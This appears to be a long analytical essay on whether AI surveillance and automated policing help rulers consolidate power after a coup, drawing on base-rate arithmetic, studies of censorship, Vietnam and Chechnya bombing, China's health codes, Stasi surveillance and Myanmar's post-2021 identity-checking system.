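Even a ruler with enough chips and records to search for opponents will sometimes be wrong about who they are. Systems for finding threats usually give each person a risk score, and someone has to choose the score above which the police act. Lowering that threshold reduces false negatives (real threats the system misses) but increases false positives (innocent people it flags). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

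Suppose ten people in a city are plotting against the regime. If the police arrest everyone who scores above 60 out of 100, they might catch nine of the plotters along with 5,000 innocent people. If they raise the threshold to 90, they might catch only four plotters but just 50 innocent people. Unless the scores improve, the police can't catch nine plotters and only 50 innocent people at any threshold.

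These mistakes could slow consolidation, because the police waste time on harmless people and because wrongful punishment may create new opponents.

### Ten threats in a million people

Most mistakes are false alarms, because real plotters are so rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. Let b be the base rate (the share of people who really are threats), s the share of threats that the system flags, and f the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. Then:

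share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is 0.00001, s is 0.99 and f is 0.01. The system would flag nearly all of the ten threats, but also about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. If each case took an officer two working days to check, the checks would keep 80 officers busy for a year. A country of 100 million would need 8,000 officers to finish in the same time. A large police force could spare that many, but a year is a long time for a new ruler to wait.

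The distinction between s and f matters because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 999,990 of the million people, and a seller could truthfully call it 99.999 per cent accurate.

### Whether better AI removes the problem

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't solve this, because "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". Better AI wouldn't change the formula, but it could make f much smaller. The table shows what happens in their example as accuracy improves.

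| Accuracy | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 99.999% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

At 99.99 per cent, the police would have about 110 people to investigate, which is a manageable number for a city of a million.

A ruler may not need such an accurate system, because AI could check the flags cheaply. It could read each person's messages, compare their travel with that of other suspects and look for innocent explanations. If this second check were also 99 per cent accurate, and its errors were unrelated to those of the original scan, the 10,000 false alarms would fall to 100. At $20 a case, the second check would cost about $200,000. This is a strong objection to the claim that alerts must either wait for human reviewers or go unchecked.

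However, the second check would probably repeat some of the first check's mistakes. A journalist who phones opposition politicians, or the cousin of a known dissident, may look suspicious however many times the AI reads the records. If a tenth of the false alarms were people like this, whom the second check could never clear, about 1,090 would remain instead of 100. Officers would have to interview or follow them, so the work would still take weeks or months.

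The base rate of disloyalty is also much higher among insiders. Suppose 40 of an army's 2,000 colonels are disloyal. A system that is 99 per cent accurate would flag nearly all 40, along with about 20 loyal colonels, so about two-thirds of those flagged would be disloyal. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, it would flag 36 disloyal colonels and 196 loyal ones, so about one in six would be disloyal. The calibration dilemma is therefore much milder for the people most dangerous to a new ruler. But each mistake matters more, because a wrongly arrested colonel has a regiment and friends in other regiments, and so is better able to retaliate than a wrongly arrested shopkeeper.

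A regime would also struggle to measure the system's accuracy. If the system made no false alarms in a test on 10,000 people known to be innocent, the true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. The regime would have far fewer known plotters to test it on, perhaps a dozen if it had just defeated a coup. Even if the system flagged all twelve, it might miss about a fifth of plotters in general. The next plotters will also have learned from the mistakes of the ones who were caught.

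Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well for some kinds of repression. It can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect and a photograph. It is much less reliable at picking out dangerous people among millions whom nobody has reason to suspect. A ruler who already has a list of opponents, as many plotters do, can therefore use AI effectively from the start.

### How people and officials distort the data

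The accuracy figures depend on people behaving the same way after the police start using the system. But Roberts points out that dissidents change their habits once they learn what the government is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Adaptation also hinders the opposition. People who can only talk in person organise slowly, and a colonel who starts leaving their phone at home every Thursday may attract attention. This slower organising could help a new ruler even if the system identified nobody.

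Officials distort data too. Local officials have a reason to hide unrest when leaders demand stability, and may report threats that don't exist when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also gain by overstating how well their products work. AI could reduce some of this distortion by reading messages and camera footage instead of relying on officials' reports, but officials would still record who had been arrested and whether the arrest was justified. If the police never admit to arresting an innocent person, a system that learns from their files will treat every arrest as correct and flag more people like those already in prison.

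### Training a censor on censored speech

Fear also causes preference falsification, where people publicly support a regime they privately oppose. This is why AI struggled to recognise dissent in the work by Eddie Yang that Roberts described. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes the experiment. Yang used a model from a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. Yang could then test how well AI trained on different kinds of data recognised sensitive posts.

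Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. Adding Weibo posts barely helped, because the extra posts had the same gaps. But accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write more freely. Farrell points out that Chinese censors might therefore depend on free speech abroad.

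The foreign posts are only a partial substitute. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, argues that people inside China use puns, homophones and cultural references that rarely appear on Western platforms. Law says this is one reason Chinese companies still employ human censors to judge ambiguous posts.

Newer AI probably reduces the problem. *The party's AI* (2025), a report from the Australian think tank ASPI, finds that China now uses large language models to automate censorship. Developers typically train such models on text from around the world, including much that China would censor, so the models start with some of the information that Yang had to add. They can also often work out an unfamiliar joke from its context. Yang's experiment predates these changes, so its results may overstate how badly a late-2026 system would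 do. However, Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough to solve the problem.

A recent case suggests that censors can catch up quickly. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. Law describes how posts about the conversation spread on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed them. One user sent a colleague a private joke containing the word for immortality, and the colleague never received it. The short delay before censors acted did little harm to an established government facing only embarrassment, but in the first days after a coup, the same delay could let people learn where a crowd was gathering or which regiment had refused its orders.

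### How many mistakes a ruler can afford

A ruler might simply accept the mistakes. Suppose that punishing an innocent person costs the ruler c and missing a real threat costs L. If p is the probability that someone is a threat, it is worth punishing them when:

p > c / (c + L)

If missing a threat is 1,000 times as harmful to a ruler as punishing someone wrongly, the cut-off for punishment is about a 0.1 per cent chance that the person is a threat. In the example with 10,000 false alarms, almost exactly that share of flags are correct, so a sufficiently frightened and ruthless ruler could decide to arrest everyone flagged. This may help explain Pan's observation that Chinese officials tolerate many false positives. The calibration dilemma therefore constrains a ruler only if wrongful punishment does the ruler substantial harm, which depends largely on how people react to it.

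Political scientists distinguish selective repression, which targets individuals for what they are suspected of doing, from indiscriminate repression, which falls on people regardless of what they individually did. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) explains why indiscriminate repression can backfire. If the government is about as likely to kill people who stay out of a rebellion as those who join, staying out doesn't keep them safe, so they lose little by joining, and the rebels may even protect them.

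Automated policing could still deter opposition despite these mistakes, because deterrence depends on the gap between an innocent person's risk of arrest and a real opponent's, not on the share of prisoners who are innocent. In the example with 99 per cent accuracy, almost everyone arrested would be innocent. But an innocent person would have only a 1 per cent chance of arrest, compared with 99 per cent for a real opponent, so it would still be much safer to stay loyal.

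The gap in risk between opponents and everyone else would be much smaller if opponents learned to hide. If the system flagged only 3 per cent of them and still flagged 1 per cent of everyone else, opposition would add two percentage points to a person's risk of being flagged. People also don't know the true rates, but they see which of their neighbours the police take away. If nearly all of those taken are harmless, people may reasonably conclude that loyalty offers no protection.

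### Bombing by computer score in Vietnam

The best evidence on whether indiscriminate violence backfires comes from the Vietnam War, in which a computer helped choose bombing targets. American officers regularly filled in questionnaires about the security of each hamlet, a small cluster of homes, in South Vietnam. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a score from 1 to 5, with lower scores for less secure hamlets. The US Air Force used these scores, along with other information, to plan its weekly bombing missions.

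Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, noticed that the computer rounded each score to a whole number before printing it. A hamlet scoring 2.49 would appear as a 2, and one scoring 2.51 as a 3. Although the two were almost equally secure, aircraft were significantly more likely to bomb the one just below the cut-off. This let Dell and Querubin compare similar hamlets to estimate the effect of the bombing itself. They also found no effects during a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the scores but nobody distributed them.

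The table gives their estimates of how moving from no bombing to the average amount changed the probability of various outcomes.

| Outcome | Change in probability |
|---|---|
| The village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad | +27 percentage points |
| The Viet Cong's political organisation is active | +25 points |
| The Viet Cong attack officials, local forces or civilians | +9 points |
| The local government collects taxes | −25 points |
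| Children have access to a primary school | −16 points |
| People take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 points |

These are large effects. On average, 38 per cent of villages had a guerrilla squad. Bombing strengthened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, and damaged the local administration that a government needs to consolidate power.

Bombing reduced a hamlet's security, which lowered its next quarterly score and made further bombing more likely. An automated policing system could create the same loop if wrongful arrests angered a neighbourhood and the system treated that anger as a reason for more arrests there. The ruler might break this loop by having the AI measure the effects of earlier arrests, but only if someone thought to check whether the arrests were causing the unrest.

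Kocher and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used data on more than 10,000 hamlets from the second half of 1969, with control rated on a five-step scale from full government to full insurgent control. Of the hamlets that insurgents fully controlled in July, 74 per cent of those bombed in September were still fully under insurgent control in December, compared with 51 per cent of the others. Among hamlets under moderate insurgent control, about 39 per cent of those bombed had moved towards the government, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

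American aircraft concentrated on areas where the insurgents were already strong, so these comparisons could partly reflect the choice of targets. Kocher and colleagues tried to correct for this by accounting for control in the surrounding district and using several statistical methods. Dell and Querubin doubt one of these methods because it relies on earlier insurgent activity, which could affect later activity even without bombing. Their own rounding test is more convincing, and its result is in the same direction.

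Still, bombing a hamlet is very different from arresting someone at home. Half the bombs from one common American bomber landed more than 447 feet (136 metres) from the target, so even with a perfect computer score, it could not have killed a guerrilla and spared the family next door. The Vietnamese evidence therefore applies most directly to a ruler who uses AI to choose whole districts for punishment, or who sends drones and artillery against neighbourhoods because there are too few police to arrest individuals.

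### Shelling in Chechnya

Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found the opposite in Chechnya. Russian forces shelled villages there between 2000 and 2005, often at random intervals, and some of the soldiers were drunk, so chance partly determined which villages they hit. Lyall matched villages that were shelled with similar ones that weren't, then compared how insurgent attacks changed in each. Attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

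Kocher and colleagues suggest that the two wars may differ because of how the rebels were organised. Chechen groups were small and local, so frightened villagers may have been able to persuade fighters to leave or stop attacking. The Viet Cong had a strict hierarchy and support from North Vietnam, so villagers had much less influence over them.

They also point out that the studies measured different things. An area may have few attacks because the government controls it, or because the insurgents control it and have nobody there to fight. Fewer attacks near a Chechen village therefore don't prove that the Russians had gained control. But the difference in measures can't fully explain the disagreement, because Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased attacks as well as insurgent control.

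The amount of violence may also matter. Russia had already devastated much of Chechnya, and by 2000 many people there may have had little strength left to resist. A government that kills enough people can sometimes destroy a rebellion faster than its violence creates new rebels. It may also be easier to frighten people into inactivity for a few months than to make them cooperate for years.

A few quiet months could be very useful to a new ruler, even if resentment returned later. The Chechen result therefore weakens the claim that repression based on poor information must fail quickly. But neither war closely resembles the aftermath of a coup. Dell and Querubin note that people may react more angrily when a foreign power kills civilians, so the backlash in Vietnam could be larger than a domestic ruler would face. On the other hand, the American and Russian forces had little reason to fear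 that soldiers from the villages they shelled would overthrow the governments in Washington and Moscow. A junta could face more of this risk, because its army may include many conscripts from the province it is shelling.

### Digital surveillance and selective repression

Better surveillance could reduce the backlash if digital information makes repression more selective. In *Repression Technology*, Anita Gohdes (2020) tested whether it does, using records of government killings during the Syrian civil war. Gohdes trained software to read descriptions of the deaths and separate targeted killings, such as those where the government had singled out the victim, from untargeted ones. A larger share of the killings were targeted where people had better internet access.

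One explanation is that people who are online reveal whom they know and what they plan. A government that cuts off the internet makes it harder for its opponents to organise, but also loses this information. Many new regimes face the same choice in their first days. But the Syrian government chose where to leave the internet on, and may have chosen places where it already intended to use more selective methods, so the pattern doesn't prove that internet access led it to use them.

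In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), Xu Xu studied a more peaceful setting, Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance systems at different times. Xu compared changes in local government between counties that had just adopted the systems and counties that had not. Surveillance led to more arrests of political activists and less spending on public goods. Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its opponents are has to keep the whole population fairly content, whereas one that can identify the most determined opponents can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

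These results count against the strongest version of the calibration dilemma, since better information seems to have helped both governments choose their targets. They don't show that either government could find opponents who had never revealed themselves. Activists are often easy to identify because they sign petitions and speak in public, which a colonel planning a coup would avoid.

Xu also found that local spending on public security rose, so surveillance did not simply replace police work with cheaper software. Law cites an estimate by a Taiwanese research institute that China spent about 1,332 billion yuan on maintaining stability in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. A new ruler with less money might have to choose between checking alerts properly and paying the army.

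Despite its mistakes, surveillance seems to have helped the Chinese government suppress protests. In *AI-tocracy*, Martin Beraja and colleagues combined data on Chinese protests with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Carrozza and colleagues found that protests in China have continued to increase, but they might have increased faster without the cameras.

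### China's health codes

China's health codes show how quickly a state can introduce automated control and how people react to its errors. Hangzhou introduced a code in February 2020 with help from the technology company Alibaba, and about 200 cities had similar systems within weeks. An app assigned each person a colour based on information such as their travel, contacts and health reports. Green usually let someone move freely, while yellow or red could mean quarantine. Guards checked the colours at stations, shops and housing compounds.

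China's health code, which controlled people's movements, is good evidence for the fast view. It reached hundreds of millions of people in far less time than the FBI needed to replace its case files. But China already had payment apps that almost everyone used, a national identity number, and neighbourhood committees that could keep people indoors. Most people also accepted the restrictions at first because they feared the virus. A junta that introduced a similar code to find its opponents could not expect the same cooperation.

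The codes had errors from the start. In March 2020, Chinese media reported that errors in phone location data had sent people into quarantine. Someone who lived near a district boundary, for example, could appear to have visited an infected area without leaving home. Anastasopoulos and Lian emphasise that people often received no clear explanation for a red code and had no practical way to appeal. Better AI could have reduced these simple errors in records and rules, but health officials would still have had to choose how much infection risk to accept.

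In 2022, local officials deliberately used the codes against people who were no health risk. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen deposits that April, and depositors began travelling to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June, many found that their codes had turned red. The city's disciplinary authorities later concluded that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors without authorisation, and punished five officials.

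The officials knew exactly whom they wanted to stop, so this was not an error of prediction, and the system let them act remotely within days. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the case as evidence that automated control is brittle, because the public saw that officials could use a health measure for political purposes. But it also shows that such a system can help a ruler who already has a list of targets. The red codes delayed the depositors without ending their campaign. Hundreds of them protested in Zhengzhou on 10 July, and men in plain clothes attacked them. The authorities then began to repay customers with smaller deposits.

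Larger protests followed in November. On the 24th, a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Much of the city had been under lockdown for over three months, and many people believed the restrictions had kept residents from escaping, which officials denied. Crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and many other cities, and some held up blank sheets of paper to protest without writing anything that censors or police could object to. On 7 December, the government abandoned many of its main restrictions.

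Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for a pattern in which a government tightens control until its mistakes provoke a reaction, then suddenly loosens it. They argue that years of arbitrary restrictions and unresolved complaints about automated control led to open protest.

The lockdowns probably explain much more of the anger than the codes do. China had used health codes for almost three years before the protests spread nationwide, but in 2022 more infectious variants led cities to impose long and repeated lockdowns, including one that confined most of Shanghai's 25 million people for about two months. A lockdown applies to everyone in a building or district, including people with green codes, so a perfectly accurate app would not have spared them. A protester who hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge that October demanded food instead of virus tests and freedom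 instead of lockdowns. Carrozza and colleagues also attribute the protests to frustration with the zero-COVID policy.

The codes still contributed to the protests, because they helped officials enforce the policy for longer than they could have with paper passes. By 2022, many cities also required frequent virus tests to keep a code green. Wrongful red codes and the events in Henan gave people further reasons to distrust the system. But the protests are not a direct measure of the backlash against false positives, since most people confined to their homes were there because of the policy, not a mistaken prediction.

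The protests were also only one reason for the reversal. The government had already announced a modest easing on 11 November, infections were spreading despite the restrictions, and the policy was damaging the economy. Police later traced and detained some protesters, partly by using phone data. Xi had begun a third term as party leader only a month before the protests and faced no visible challenge from the army. Waiting almost two weeks to change course would have been much riskier for a ruler whose generals were still deciding whom to support.

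## Legitimacy and hidden discontent under surveillance

A ruler who arrested every real opponent and nobody else would still gain no supporters by doing so. Legitimacy is the belief among subjects or officials that a ruler has a right to their obedience, and a general who recently took power by force usually has little of it.

### Legitimation, repression and co-optation

Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, argues that lasting autocracies depend on legitimation, repression and co-optation. Legitimation means winning the public's consent, or at least its toleration. Repression punishes opposition. Co-optation ties powerful insiders to the ruler, usually through a bargain.

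People may support a government for what it delivers, such as jobs and safe streets, or for what it stands for, such as a religion or a national cause. Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, won votes for decades partly because people remembered good economic times. It lost the presidency in 2000, when younger voters without those memories turned against it.

A ruler without legitimacy has to spend more on repression and co-optation. Suppose a city has a million people, and the police spend $200 a year on each person who would disobey if they could. This costs $20 million a year if 10 per cent of people would disobey, and $100 million if half would. Insiders are also harder to win over when the regime has no cause or record to offer them. Gerschewski points out in *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* that rulers have limited money for repression and co-optation, and that repression can itself destroy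 legitimacy.

Gerschewski thinks all three supports take time to build, which suggests that consolidation would stay slow. But a new ruler may need little more than toleration in the first few years, and that is a low standard to meet. In 2013 he also conceded that the evidence for why legitimacy matters to autocracies was only anecdotal.

### Why quiet populations can suddenly revolt

Toleration of a government is hard to measure because of preference falsification, in which people pretend to support a government they oppose. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) models this as a choice between safety and integrity. Opposing the government openly is dangerous when few others do it, but pretending to support it is uncomfortable, especially for people who hate it. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer, and each person has a point at which they switch.

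Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number of other people who must act before that person will. Each hour, the protesters are everyone whose threshold is no higher than the number of people who were protesting an hour earlier.

Suppose ten people are in a square. The first will protest alone, the second will protest once one other person does, the third once two others do, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and then the third, until all ten are protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others, the first still protests, but nobody joins.

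| Thresholds of the ten people | Average threshold | How many protest |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 0, and nine people who would never protest | None | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

Before anyone acts, all four groups look equally loyal. Even after the first person protests, a ruler can't tell the second group, which was one person away from a revolt, from the third, where everyone except the protester is content. The fourth group is the most ready to revolt but also the quietest. It is adapted from an example in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020).

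Iran shows how badly hidden discontent can mislead people. Kuran describes a CIA study that judged the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he left the country. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

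Rulers often worsen their own ignorance of what people think. In *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule*, Gerschewski describes a note that an East German diplomat in North Korea sent home in 1967. Officials at a polling station had provided an unsharpened pencil, and when an older woman asked what to do with her ballot paper, they made her put it in the box. This guaranteed the result but kept the government from learning what she thought.

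New rulers who came to power through a revolution have a particular reason to worry about hidden opposition. Kuran argues that they remember how quickly support for the old regime collapsed, which helps explain why they so often repress and indoctrinate people who risked their lives to help them.

### Whether AI could measure hidden discontent

Rulers don't need AI to estimate how many people are hiding their opinions. Ordinary surveys are unreliable because people under surveillance censor their answers, as The Loop's *Why autocrats’ strategies of legitimation are worth studying* notes. Researchers can partly avoid this with a list experiment, in which half the respondents see three harmless statements and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with. If the first group agrees with 1.8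 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own view.

Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments in a 2024 study of support for the Communist Party in China. More than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments put support at 50 to 70 per cent.

AI might go further by estimating each person's views from their messages, purchases and travel, as Amodei suggests. This could reveal a great deal of discontent, but thresholds would be much harder to estimate. The second person in the square may not know whether they would need one companion or two, and the answer could depend on how the police behaved that morning. Even perfect surveillance of Khomeini's inner circle in early 1978 would have shown that its leader expected to lose. Kuran's *Now out of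 Never* (1991) similarly argues that Eastern Europeans who hid their opinions before 1989 misled even themselves about the chances of a successful uprising.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that fear-based stability carries a "hidden debt", because a regime that advertises how much it can see encourages people to feign loyalty. If people believe AI reads their private messages, they may start to feign loyalty there too.

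However, exact thresholds may matter less than the example suggests. Macy and Evtushenko simulated people who act slightly unpredictably, occasionally joining a protest too early or staying away when they would normally go. In these simulations, the unpredictability made the outcome less sensitive to any one person's threshold and therefore easier to predict.

The same thing happens in the square. Suppose the first person in the second group protests every day, and each of the other nine has a 5 per cent chance each day of joining on impulse. If any one of them joins, there are two protesters, which is enough to bring in everyone else. The chance of this is 37 per cent on the first day and 96 per cent within a week. A ruler who knew only that most people were fairly close to protesting could therefore predict serious trouble, but not the day it would start.

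A ruler can also prevent a protest without predicting it. If fear makes everyone in the first group wait for one more person to protest before joining, the thresholds run from 1 to 10, so nobody starts. Arresting the one person who would protest alone has the same effect. Both methods leave the discontent in place, so the protest could still happen if people saw the police hesitate and became a little braver.

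### Stasi informers and Chinese facial recognition

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of about 16 million people. The regime still collapsed that autumn. Gerschewski attributes the collapse to citizens' disenchantment with the gap between official promises and daily life, although the Soviet Union's decision not to intervene also mattered a great deal.

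*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) studies how Stasi spying affected people by comparing areas with different numbers of informers. A simple comparison would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers in places that were already distrustful. The paper therefore compares areas on either side of administrative borders, where living conditions were similar but the density of informers could differ, and uses only the differences that came from how the Stasi organised itself.

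Lichter and colleagues found that areas where the regime had more spies had lower trust in other people and in institutions long after German reunification, as well as lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. These results suggest that surveillance can damage trust and prosperity, on which legitimacy partly depends. But they describe life after the regime fell. While it was in power, distrust between neighbours may have helped the government, because people who suspect one another of informing are slower to organise.

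Research on China gives stronger evidence that surveillance helps a ruler while it is running. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues found that police purchases of facial recognition reduced later unrest. The data covered 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police tended to buy the technology soon after unrest, so places with more of it could have more protests even if it worked well.

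Beraja and colleagues got round this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, so the result is less likely to merely reflect richer or more modern local governments. Police forces that bought more of the technology also hired fewer officers afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

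The Stasi and facial-recognition results are compatible, because people can protest less and trust the government less at the same time. Higher thresholds for protesting would also reduce protests, even if nobody's private opinion had changed. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI has been the main reason for China's stability so far.

Some people do support surveillance, however. Roberts told Truex that many Chinese people favour facial recognition because of crime. In a 2022 study, Xu, Kostka and Cao surveyed 750 students about China's social credit systems, which reward and punish people and companies for their behaviour. Describing the systems' repressive potential to some of the students significantly reduced their support, whereas describing the benefits for social order made no difference. Support for surveillance may therefore depend on most people not seeing how the government uses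 it against opponents, which is harder to hide in the months after a coup.

### AI propaganda

A ruler could also use AI to create legitimacy directly. Roberts sees plenty of evidence that AI writes persuasively, perhaps more persuasively than people. Pan doubts that the effects found in experiments will carry over to ordinary life. Someone in an experiment may read a single message, but voters in a real election hear from many candidates who all have the same tools.

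This doubt applies less to a dictatorship, which can silence the other candidates. Pan and Roberts both worry that if most people get their information from a few AI models, whoever controls those models could influence what they read. Roberts compares this to the years before cable television, when a few channels reached nearly everybody. China already blocks ChatGPT and requires domestic companies to censor their models' answers.

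Even without competition, people may not believe what they read. Truex's unpublished research suggests that Chinese readers know the *People's Daily* is a propaganda outlet and allow for its bias. According to Roberts, studies of messages tailored to individuals have not shown large effects, though tailoring might still work on a few important people. A new ruler would be very interested in influencing people such as colonels this way, but they have more reason than most readers to ask who sent a message.

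Propaganda could also help a ruler without making anyone loyal. Pan mentions an economic model in which rational people who can't tell which media to trust learn less. A confused public wouldn't believe in the ruler's right to govern, but it might doubt reports that a regiment had mutinied or that thousands of people were gathering in the capital.

AI could do more for legitimacy by making people better off. According to Gerschewski, China's Communist Party regained public support after the 1989 Tiananmen protests partly through economic growth. But this took years, and a new ruler would have to stay in power in the meantime.

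### Whether belief matters when machines enforce

Gerschewski argues that repression alone can't sustain a regime, citing a saying attributed to the French statesman Talleyrand that you can do anything with bayonets except sit on them. But the saying depends on people holding the bayonets. In the earlier example, a ruler whom half the city opposed paid $100 million a year for policing, while a more popular one paid $20 million. If AI and robots made policing ten times cheaper, the unpopular ruler would pay $10 million, half of what the popular one used to pay. If repression became cheap enough, it could replace much of what legitimacy provides.

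As AI improves, a ruler could probably do without officials' belief in the government's legitimacy sooner than that of soldiers and police. A tax inspector who thinks the new government is illegitimate can stall, but expert-level AI could do the inspector's job. The beliefs of soldiers and police would matter until robots could make arrests. If the AI followed rules like Anthropic's, under which Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, a ruler might still need an appearance of legality to get its help. A junta would then be at a disadvantage compared with a leader who staged a self-coup and had a favourable ruling from a friendly court.

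The public's belief in the ruler's legitimacy would still matter to some extent for as long as the ruler needed people's work, because resentful people can do the minimum and keep useful information to themselves. Once machines did nearly all the work and the policing, the ruler would mainly need the public not to sabotage anything, and fear might be enough for that.

Foreign governments' views would lose the least importance, because automation at home doesn't change who controls money and supplies abroad. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. No country formally recognised the Taliban government until Russia did in July 2025, yet the Taliban kept power throughout with very little technology. A regime that relied on imported chips and robots would have more to lose than the Taliban did if foreign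 governments refused to deal with it.

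## Myanmar since the 2021 coup

Myanmar's generals seized power six months before the Taliban did and have bought far more technology. They have built a national identity database, an internet firewall and a system for catching wanted people at checkpoints and hotels, but in December 2026 they were still fighting a civil war.

### The coup and the strikes

The military inherited its first AI surveillance from the elected government. On 14 December 2020, seven weeks before the coup, officials began using 335 cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, according to Human Rights Watch. The cameras scanned faces and number plates and alerted the authorities to anyone on a wanted list. The Chinese company Huawei supplied equipment for the project but said the recognition software was not its own.

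On 1 February 2021, the military arrested the country's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, and took power, alleging fraud in the November 2020 election. On 13 February it suspended the rules that required a court order to search people, watch them or hold them for more than 24 hours. Within two weeks of the coup, the regime had a working facial recognition system and almost no legal limits on using it. But the system's cameras covered eight townships around one city, and people were protesting all over the country.

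State workers also went on strike, starting with hospital doctors within days of the coup. Teachers, railway staff, bank employees and ministry clerks joined them in what became the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM). By May the military had suspended more than 125,000 schoolteachers, over a quarter of the total, according to the Myanmar Teachers' Federation. Banks closed branches and cash became scarce. The World Bank estimated that the economy shrank by 18 per cent in the year to September 2021, though the pandemic and the violence also contributed.

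The strikers had less leverage than Iran's oil workers did in 1978. Myanmar's army had its own hospitals and companies, and foreign firms kept the offshore gas fields running, so the regime kept earning money from gas exports. It could also go a long time without teachers, although it governed badly without them. The strikes did weaken the administration, however, and police were still looking for participants years later.

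### From protest to civil war

After security forces crushed the protests, many young people left the cities and formed guerrilla units called People's Defence Forces (PDFs). They found allies among the ethnic armies on the country's borders, some of which had fought the central government for decades (AFP, *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on*, eNCA, 2026). The military lost its first town on 24 July 2021, according to BNI-Myanmar Peace Monitor's *The Junta's Campaign to Recapture Resistance-Controlled Towns* (2026).

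The military's worst losses came after 27 October 2023, when three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive called Operation 1027. The military lost 91 towns in ten months, according to ISP-Myanmar's *Resistance Forces' Control Areas Expanded* (2025). One of them was Lashio, the seat of a regional military command. At their peak, the rebels came close to Mandalay, the country's second-largest city.

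### How PSMS works

In March 2024, during these defeats, the military introduced the Person Scrutinisation and Monitoring System (PSMS), according to Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group. PSMS depends on a database that the immigration ministry began building in 2022 by copying paper records for what it said were 52 million citizens. The ministry then started scanning fingerprints, faces and irises. Many old entries in the paper records were illegible, and an immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that clerks often had to guess at the contents (*Electronic oppression*, 2025).

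The database marks people the authorities want to arrest. Officials had used it at airports and passport offices since at least 2023, and in March 2025 police began using it on main roads. A bus driver's assistant collects the passengers' identity cards, and an officer types their details into a tablet connected to the database. The police detain any passenger whose record is marked. Checking everyone takes too long, so on one bus in May 2025 an officer picked out only young people from areas where the resistance was strong.

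Officials can check guests at hotels and passengers at ticket counters in the same way. The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, says police reportedly arrested a woman in her twenties after a hotel registered her through PSMS.

It's unclear how much PSMS relies on AI. Human Rights Myanmar says its facial recognition can identify people from their faces alone, but Frontier Myanmar's sources said that in practice officials were looking people up by hand. *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism*, a Fulcrum commentary by the researcher Su Mon Thazin Aung, reports that the authorities have not fully integrated the system and still rely on informers and hand-made watchlists. Equipment may vary between checkpoints.

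The military says PSMS led to 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Frontier Myanmar attributes the figure to police in Mandalay Region alone, and notes that it includes alleged deserters and people police described as common criminals, so it is not a count of captured dissidents. The figure also doesn't show how many of these people police would have caught with a printed list, or how many they arrested by mistake.

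PSMS's main political targets number about 50,000, according to Fulcrum and to an opposition database cited in Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026). That is about one in every thousand people in Myanmar. PSMS therefore has the easier task of finding people the regime already suspects.

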